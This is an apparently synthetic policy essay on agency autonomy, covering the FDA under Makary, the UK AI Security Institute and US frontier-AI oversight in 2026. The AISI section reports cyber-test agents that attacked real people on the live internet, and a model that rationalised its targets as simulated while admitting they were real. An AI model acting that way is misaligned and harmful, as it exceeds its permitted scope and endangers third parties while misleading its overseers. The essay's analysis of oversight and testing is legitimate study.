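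The published evidence was thin, though. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that the agency's memo explaining the decision was six pages long, compared with more than 90 for a menthol product from Juul the year before. The memo appeared more than a month after the authorization and omitted the number of smokers in the Glas study. That study found no statistically significant difference between the fruit and tobacco flavours in helping people switch from cigarettes.

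FDA scientists had signed off on several Glas flavours in February, but a senior official who reported to Makary had blocked the decision, so White House pressure may have moved the agency closer to its own reviewers. The guidance is better evidence that the FDA had lost its independence, because the people who knew most about the subject had no say in it.

### Why Makary left

Makary resigned on May 12. Days earlier, according to Scientific American, there were reports that Trump had approved a plan to fire him. Trump would not say whether he had asked for the resignation, only that Makary was "a great guy" who was "having some difficulty".

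Other people gave more specific reasons for Makary's exit. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump had pressed a reluctant Makary to approve flavoured vapes. Anti-abortion groups wanted him out because he had not tightened the rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, and investors complained about unpredictable decisions on drugs. In Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026), the analyst Chris Meekins suggests that his management style and choice of staff may have led to his exit. According to STAT's *Makary departs FDA amid turmoil as Diamantas, agency’s top food official, steps in*, a group inside the health department had spent months looking for ways to remove him.

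On November 10, a week after Republican losses in the midterm elections, Makary told Politico that White House and health department aides had pressed him about "getting more vapes approved and catering to lobbyists" instead of about cures or healthy food, as Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026) reports. The White House did not immediately respond. A few days earlier, Calley Means, a former adviser to Kennedy, had accused officials of serving special interests, which the White House disputed.

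Makary had an interest in saying that he lost his job for standing up to lobbyists, but reports of the pressure had appeared in May, well before he aired his grievances in public. The tobacco industry's donations also make his accusation more plausible. Tahir (2026), in *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*, used federal records to show that the industry had given heavily to the president's political movement while the administration pursued policies that helped the industry. This does not prove that the donations caused the decision, since the White House also thought vaping mattered to young voters.

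Brian King, a former FDA tobacco chief who now works for an anti-smoking group, says every White House takes an interest in tobacco, but he objects to pressure on particular agency decisions (National Center for Health Research, *Next FDA chief to face similar headwinds after Makary’s ouster*). In Carpenter's terms, such pressure marks the loss of autonomy. Makary wanted to refuse the vapes, but the FDA approved them, as the president wanted.

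### The search for a successor

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and a friend of Donald Trump Jr., took over as acting commissioner. In August President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a physician on his White House staff, but he withdrew her name on November 17, the day before a Senate committee was due to vote.

The Associated Press' *White House pulls U.S. FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026) reports that Overton needed the support of all 12 Republicans on the Senate committee. Its chairman, Bill Cassidy, had questioned her about her scientific independence and called her support for splitting up combination vaccines "almost disqualifying". Susan Collins, another Republican, was concerned about flavoured vapes. Some of Kennedy's supporters also opposed Overton, because they thought she had obstructed his agenda. An administration official told Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*, that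 she lacked support in Congress, but EconoTimes' *Trump Withdraws FDA Nominee Heidi Overton Before Senate Committee Vote* (2026) reports that Cassidy said she could have won.

The senators' questions are the best sign that some politicians in the president's party still valued an independent FDA. But Cassidy had already lost his primary, so he risked little, and he had voted for every earlier health nominee he had threatened to oppose.

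On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner, a physician and vaccine sceptic, as the next acting commissioner. According to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026), he said she had seven years' experience at the FDA and the respect of its career staff. An acting commissioner does not need Senate approval, and Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance of a confirmed commissioner before Trump's term ends. The failure of Overton's nomination may therefore have left Kennedy with more influence over the agency.

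### Its own fault?

One explanation, which Kroetsch attributes to a *New York Times* article, is that the FDA brought the crisis on itself over many years. On this view, the FDA's handling of Vioxx, opioids, Exondys and the COVID-19 tests lost it the trust that had once deterred politicians from interfering. Kroetsch himself thinks the FDA was one of many victims of a collapse of trust in expert institutions, and he blames the immediate crisis on a capricious administration.

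The timing does not fit the first explanation well. Public confidence in the FDA had already fallen sharply after Vioxx, yet Congress gave it major new powers in 2007 and 2009, and the agency kept most of its independence for well over a decade afterward. Kroetsch can also point out that the steepest fall came after a success. As a former employee, he has some reason to be kind to the agency, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent history supports him. That commission had a good safety record and still lost staff and independence under the same president.

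A gradual loss of trust, whatever its cause, can't explain why so much happened within about a year of Trump's return. At most, it explains why he faced so few consequences for it.

Polls could help settle the disagreement if pollsters asked the same question about many expert bodies every year and reported the answers by party. If the FDA's errors were to blame, trust in it should have fallen soon after each error, among supporters of both parties, and by more than trust in similar agencies. If, hypothetically, trust in the FDA fell by 25 points and trust in agencies without scandals fell by 20, the FDA's own mistakes would explain only about 5 points of its decline. The comparison should include bodies outside health, such as the weather service, because a mistake by the FDA might also reduce trust in other health agencies.

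Researchers would also need to check whether a good reputation protected agencies. They could rank agencies by their reputations in 2024 and see which ones lost staff, leaders or control over their decisions in the next two years. If admired agencies fared as badly as distrusted ones, reputation was little protection against this president, and it hardly matters why the FDA's reputation declined.

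### Powers without autonomy

The FDA's remit, meanwhile, barely changed. Congress repealed none of the main laws that gave it authority over drugs, devices and tobacco. The agency did lose its rule on laboratory-developed tests, but because a judge held that it had never had the authority to issue it.

| Power | Legal position in late 2026 | How FDA leaders used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding which medicines and vaccines companies may sell | Intact | Restricted COVID-19 vaccines and promised faster reviews to favoured drugs |
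| Authorizing new tobacco products | Intact | Approved fruit-flavoured vapes after pressure from the president |
| Choosing when to enforce the rules | Largely intact, though open to challenge in court | Let some vapes and nicotine pouches go on sale before full vetting |

The FDA lost its autonomy but kept its remit because an agency is autonomous only while politicians choose to defer to it, whereas its remit is written into statutes. A president can stop deferring very quickly, but only Congress can repeal a statute, normally with the president's signature. A president who can tell the FDA what to do also has little reason to want those statutes repealed, since they now give him a say over every new medicine.

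The law protects the FDA's independence less than the agency's history might suggest. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives most of its powers to the health secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner, and the president can dismiss both. Phrases such as "appropriate for the protection of the public health" leave much to the judgement of whoever is in charge. For decades, career scientists made most of these judgements because politicians thought it risky to overrule them.

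The same powers can therefore produce opposite results under different leaders. *Trust in the FDA is collapsing* (Sonnenfeld, Ranney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA under Diamantas began to reconsider several disputed decisions from Makary's time, including decisions on treatments for melanoma and Huntington's disease. Sonnenfeld and colleagues welcome the reviews as a chance to correct mistakes, provided that the agency explains its reasoning. But a company that receives an unfavorable decision can now reasonably hope for a better one from the next commissioner, or from the White House, where both Moderna and the vape makers took their complaints.

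The FDA's conceptual power is probably more fragile than its legal powers, because companies follow its standards only if they expect those standards to last. Perrone and Kim report that drug executives value predictable decisions even more than fast ones. The FDA's methods may outlast its standing. In 2015, China began aligning its drug rules with those of the FDA and other leading regulators, and Chinese drugs now account for 26% of the world's drug licensing deals, according to a Bloomberg report that Kroetsch cites.

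Makary's own programmes are less secure. Most never went through formal rulemaking, so a successor could easily drop them. Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can also set conditions when it renews the industry fees that pay for drug reviews, as it did after Vioxx.

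## The UK AI Security Institute after its 2026 testing incident

The FDA kept its legal powers while losing much of its public standing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over AI companies, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether companies and ministers value its work. In July 2026, AI models it was testing acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Five weeks later Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released a new model without sending it to the institute first.

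### A tester without powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is a research body in the government's science department that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News. The institute cannot require companies to hand over a model, or block a release if it finds a serious danger. It therefore lacks gatekeeping and directive power, but it can gain conceptual power if companies and governments adopt its methods.

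Ministers can also change the institute's remit without a new law. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee in a letter that it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing in other ways. But he also gave it a new team on criminal misuse and told it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

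The AI Security Institute therefore narrowed the range of harms it covered when it changed its name, and did more work on those that remained. These still included harm that a model might cause without a malicious person directing it, and the institute still lists autonomous systems among its subjects. Kyle said the change matched what the public expected of such a body. That reason concerns reputation, but it came from a minister, and the change followed no obvious failure.

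Before the 2026 incident, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation, pointed out that ministers had already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Any later proposal to give it legal powers would therefore be weak evidence that the incident led to its expansion.

### The tests of July 2026

The institute's work includes testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could conduct cyberattacks. In late July it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published on August 4. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

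Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) put the figure for Mythos 5 at nine runs out of 43, or about one in five.

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, a person outside the institute recognized what the agent was attempting and refused to go along with it. The institute conceded that it had sometimes only narrowly avoided harm, that this had depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

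This near-miss was less flattering to the institute than thalidomide had been to the FDA, because the institute's own test created the danger and outsiders helped avert it.

The institute admitted that its test settings had partly enabled the behaviour. Its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most that the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.

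These faults do not explain everything, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all they needed to finish the task properly.

### Disclosure and repair

Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. A week later the institute published its account of the incident, with a 35-page technical report. It promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. It also began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour and said it planned to have METR, which evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic.

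The AI Security Institute was defending its technical reputation, since the obvious criticism was that it did not know how to run its own tests safely. It admitted specific mistakes and also presented the incident as proof of its value. It wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and called itself a capable organization with strong safety practices. It is fair to say that the institute exists to uncover such behaviour, but its claim to strong safety practices is harder to accept because it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

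The institute's openness about the incident is weak evidence about its motives. The institute could hardly have kept it quiet for long, because it had to warn the people its agents had targeted, and Anthropic and OpenAI also knew. Officials who cared only about safety would also have published, to help other testers avoid the same mistakes. Still, the institute accepted a good part of the blame, whereas the Israeli banking regulator had mostly avoided blame.

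Shepparton News thought the incident showed how lax the safeguards around testing were. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes an official at the National Cyber Security Centre who warned against relying on detection after the fact, as the institute had done. Eastern Eye was much kinder, recalling that critics had once expected the institute to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work, and saying the debate had since taken on a different tone.

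The timing also helped the institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their own models had misbehaved during tests, so the institute's mistake looked like a problem for the whole field.

On October 23 the institute published a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning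 suggests it thinks nothing is real.

The August report discussed the institute's safeguards at some length, while the October study was about the models. This shift helped the institute's reputation because it drew attention to a danger that better test settings would not remove. The study was also useful research. But the institute was investigating an incident for which it was partly responsible, so outsiders have more reason to trust a review by METR.

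The institute managed its relations with Parliament less well. In July the Commons business committee had asked to meet its staff, but the institute did not confirm the request for almost two months. It then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when the members were unavailable. The committee's chairman complained in a letter to the institute's director that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

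### The model the institute did not test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on September 1. Only approved organizations can use it. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic gave the model to American bodies for testing before release, but not to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

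Anthropic did not explain the decision, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The closest it came to giving a reason was in its launch announcement. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying there that the model was available only to a set of American organizations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

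British officials privately feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. In public, the Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. It added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

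The July incident could have contributed. A company might hesitate to give a stronger model to a tester that had just lost control of an exercise or had publicized its previous model's misconduct. But neither side has said so, and OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in July, let the institute test Astra a few weeks later. American policy, which had restricted access before the incident, is a more likely reason. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 on June 12 and lifted the restrictions only at the end of the month.

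The problem seemed to spread in late September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

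Anthropic broke no law by skipping the institute, and ministers could do little except negotiate.

### Money and standards, but no new powers

Ministers and members of Parliament made several proposals that autumn, none of which would have narrowed the institute's role. Narayan's October statement gave the institute a part in planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He was also considering how a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could require organizations to identify and report near-misses. He warned that agents might act beyond their instructions, which roughly describes what happened in July, but he did not mention the institute's incident or propose any powers for the institute.

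The government may later have added a stronger proposal to the same bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. She writes that the government would hold these powers, and it could presumably ask the institute to do the testing. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the powers when it summarized the bill on November 30.

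On October 24 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The stated purpose was to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI by testing new systems and developing technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to worries about security incidents during testing that involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in general, not specifically to the institute's incident.

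The clearest case for legal powers came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had rebuked the institute in September. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identified ten gaps in British law. There was, for example, no statutory right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee called the institute's work invaluable but stressed that the institute was "not a regulator". It wanted the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

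The committee did cite recent incidents as a reason to act, including some in which agents had broken out of test environments. That description does not fit the institute's case very well, since its staff had given its agents internet access and the agents had never escaped.

On November 29 the institute's directors wrote to warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The next day Burnham read part of the letter to senior members of Parliament and called the institute "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne, 2026,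 *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Burnham then gave the institute a larger international role. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will publish details of new international standards for the G20 group of large economies to discuss. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it, but he did not propose requiring them to.

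### Has the institute expanded?

Since July the institute has gained money but no new legal authority. It has also gained a chance to acquire conceptual power, because companies and other governments may adopt the standards it writes. The July incident probably did not cause this growth. As reasons for their plans, ministers cited AI companies' use of AI to build their next models and a recent cyberattack on Britain's pensions department that they suspected was AI-assisted.

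The sequence does not fit a loss of standing either. Ministers praised the institute throughout, and even Byrne's committee wanted to strengthen it. The institute did lose early access to at least one important model, but American policy explains that better than doubts about its competence. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder.

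So far, neither prediction fits well. The Institute was admired and received more resources, as Carpenter would expect, but there is little sign that it sought new authority when its reputation was threatened. Four months is a short time to judge, since Congress took three years to pass a drug safety law after Vioxx.

If ministers do legislate, their reasons will be better evidence than the law itself. The July tests are a poor argument for giving the institute more power, because it already fully controlled the settings that went wrong. Ministers would have a much stronger case if they cited the release of Mythos 5.1, a model the institute had no legal means of obtaining.

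## United States oversight of frontier AI models in 2026

No American law requires an AI company to get government permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system.

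The closest American equivalent of Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most advanced AI models, for the Commerce Department. It too relies on voluntary agreements. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. If any American agency was earning a reputation for judging these models, it was CAISI, but it played little visible part in what followed.

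### From hands-off to Mythos

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden order that required leading AI companies to share their safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump counted the requirement among his predecessor's most "radical practices". For months afterwards, the White House dismissed concerns about AI and national security and focused on overriding state safety laws.

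*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. The White House soon intervened in how the company deployed it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the administration were already poor and it had reason not to worsen them. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

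### The order of June 2

Trump formalized the arrangement in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

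The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security explained that month that Trump would have needed a statute to impose one, either an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

The test in the order covers only cyber capabilities, not, for instance, help with biological weapons. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. They must consult the Commerce Department through its standards institute, CAISI's parent body, but the order does not mention CAISI.

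### Two models withdrawn, one held back

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The restriction applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic found it so hard to enforce that it shut both models down for everyone.

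*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the fullest account of how the decision came about. Another private organization had claimed that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, and that the government then used verbal evidence to justify the controls. The company negotiated privately with the White House, and both models returned on July 1. Fable now had tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models.

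On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

In June, the government's power over both companies came from export controls and from their wish to stay on good terms with it. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that the government used its voluntary system to shape the release of the companies' models, but the administration reportedly finished that framework only in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

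The Commerce Department's action looks much like a jurisdictional claim, because it unexpectedly applied an export law to a product that Americans were using at home. The FDA's claims over cigarettes and laboratory tests ended in court, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, so no judge ruled on whether export law reached that far. Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute, but an unofficial permit system is hard for a company to challenge.

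The administration did not publish the framework. Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, such as Britain's. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the document.

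In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It is to carry out an accord between the White House and six developers, and it may let them set up their own body to write safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House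 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

### Expansion without an ambitious agency

The White House seems to have initiated nearly every step. Its staff intervened over Mythos, the president signed the order and created the task force, and the White House reportedly made the request to OpenAI. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls, but Londoño attributes the decision to the White House, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the White House to get them lifted. There is no public sign that CAISI asked for any of these steps.

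The government's power over AI therefore grew quickly even though no agency was trying to protect its reputation. The change began when a company announced what its model could do, and nobody had blamed CAISI or the NSA for a failure. Carpenter's account does not explain this expansion. It may help explain who received the new work, since the NSA is widely respected for its knowledge of hacking and CAISI was small and fairly new. But the NSA was also the obvious place for a classified test of cyber capabilities, regardless of its reputation.

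There are two reasons for caution. First, the NSA does not lobby in public, so it could have pressed for this role without outsiders knowing. Second, the president's own reputation was at stake. He had dismissed the danger for a year, so he would have taken much of the blame for a serious AI-assisted attack. Protecting his reputation is a plausible motive, but extending a theory about agencies to presidents would make it nearly impossible to test.

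Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have had a simpler motive, to punish Anthropic. The company and the government had been feuding for almost a year over Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count against this explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government. However, the administration asked OpenAI for a slower release but gave Anthropic an order, so the feud may have affected how harshly it acted.

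### Three bills

Congress started work on a statute in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. The draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That would have protected CAISI from the kind of reorganization a cabinet secretary used to end the Minerals Management Service. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

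On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). This version would still have overridden new state laws on a few subjects, such as outside audits and incident reports. By December Trahan had revised the bill, without Obernolte as a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, and three House members, one of them a Republican, had released a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

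The bills differ in how much the regulator could later do without going back to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's entry on coverage comes from the July version of the bill, which *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains.

| Bill | What the regulator would cover | Who could probably demand more later | When the government could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
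| FRONTIER | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with further tiers for developers that spend the most | Mainly Congress, since the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards to tighten | When the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR | Advanced models, before release | Whoever grants approval, by asking for more evidence | At any time before release, by withholding approval |
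| SAFE AI | Frontier models, before a company releases them or uses them internally, and the pace of their development | CAISI and the Commerce Department, by tightening standards and limits | When release seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |

A numerical threshold gives officials less room to claim jurisdiction than the broad wording the FDA relied on for cigarettes. But a regulator's remit can still grow without anyone deciding to expand it, because more companies cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The threshold can also exclude dangerous models. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model able to attack a power grid takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations this year. If training methods become twice as efficient, an equally capable model will take 0.8 × 10²⁶ next year and fall below the threshold.

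The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal practice into a formal licensing system, as Hashim and colleagues note, but the Commerce Department would run it instead of the NSA. Officials who judge applications can gradually demand more without a change in the statute, as the FDA did when it came to expect randomized trials. Independent organizations would check the models under both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

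The SAFE AI Act gives the regulator by far the most room to grow. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Controlling the pace of research interferes with a company much more than controlling what it sells, and CAISI could tighten the limits without a new vote in Congress. The sponsors apparently want this flexibility. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Representative Sara Jacobs' office, describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

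Pressure for the bills appears, from the public record, to have come from legislators and campaigners. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to senators asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and blamed the companies rather than CAISI.

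None of the bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Is informal control worse than an "FDA for AI"?

Londoño dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, which he thinks would lead to political favouritism and let large companies influence their regulator, but he argues that the current arrangement may be worse. An approval agency set up by Congress must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, publish them and allow appeals, and its statute limits what it can do. With Fable, the public never learned what made the model too dangerous or what would have made it safe. The administration chose a punishment nobody had foreseen, and it could choose another next time. He wants Congress to pass a law with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks.

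Londoño's argument is strong on predictability. He also warns that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but his account of Fable suggests something more troubling, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with the tests and the government acted against it anyway. His picture of the FDA is too favourable, because the FDA's statute did not stop Moderna and the vape makers from appealing to the White House, though a statute does give companies a standard to sue over.

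Critics who want more regulation raise much the same objections. Transformer says the system is arbitrary and acts only after the fact. It agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but not in this way. By late June, even some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). According to RANE, the restrictions could also slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors.

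Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) defends the order in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that it laid the groundwork for a workable system but should not have left participation voluntary. On this view, the answer to Londoño is to keep the tests and the early access and put them into law. A defender could also point out that the administration acted within about two months of the Mythos announcement, while Congress had still passed nothing by December. Speed matters when models improve this quickly, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Its sponsors tried to address this delay by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately. The government could then act as fast as it did against Fable, but under a statute that a court could hold it to.

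## Would an AI safety regulator widen its remit?

If Congress passes one of the three bills on frontier AI, the United States will have a regulator with legal power over the most advanced models. The European Union already has one, the AI Office, which gained the power to enforce its rules on these models in August 2026. Whether such a regulator would expand beyond its original remit depends on how clearly a law can define what it covers, and on who could stop the regulator from expanding.

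### What drug approval takes for granted

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether approval regulation would work for frontier AI. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to allow or refuse the next step. They listed the conditions that make this possible for medicines and compared each with the situation in AI.

A drug remains the same molecule whoever prescribes it, but an AI model may change after approval. A customer can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it act by itself. Either change can make it more dangerous, so the regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A model can also be dangerous before it is sold, because thieves could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need permission for a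 large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. Of all their conditions, this one matters most for expansion, because officials could extend their control back to training or forward to modified copies and plausibly say that they were still regulating the same thing.

The FDA also knows which companies it regulates. In 2024 the leading AI developers were well known too, but Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper training methods might let many smaller organizations build powerful models. Companies also often use models they didn't build, and they may know too little about those models to test them properly. A regulator might want to license these companies as well, and there are many of them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that if the "AI market" included every firm developing AI for internal use, Walmart would be an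 AI company.

Drug reviewers can measure most of the risks they care about. For example, they know that drugs can damage the liver, and large trials show how often a particular drug does so. Nobody has a comparable list of risks for AI. Carpenter and Ezell liken current safety tests to the stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use. Without an agreed measure of danger, officials can always justify one more test, though companies can more easily dispute every test.

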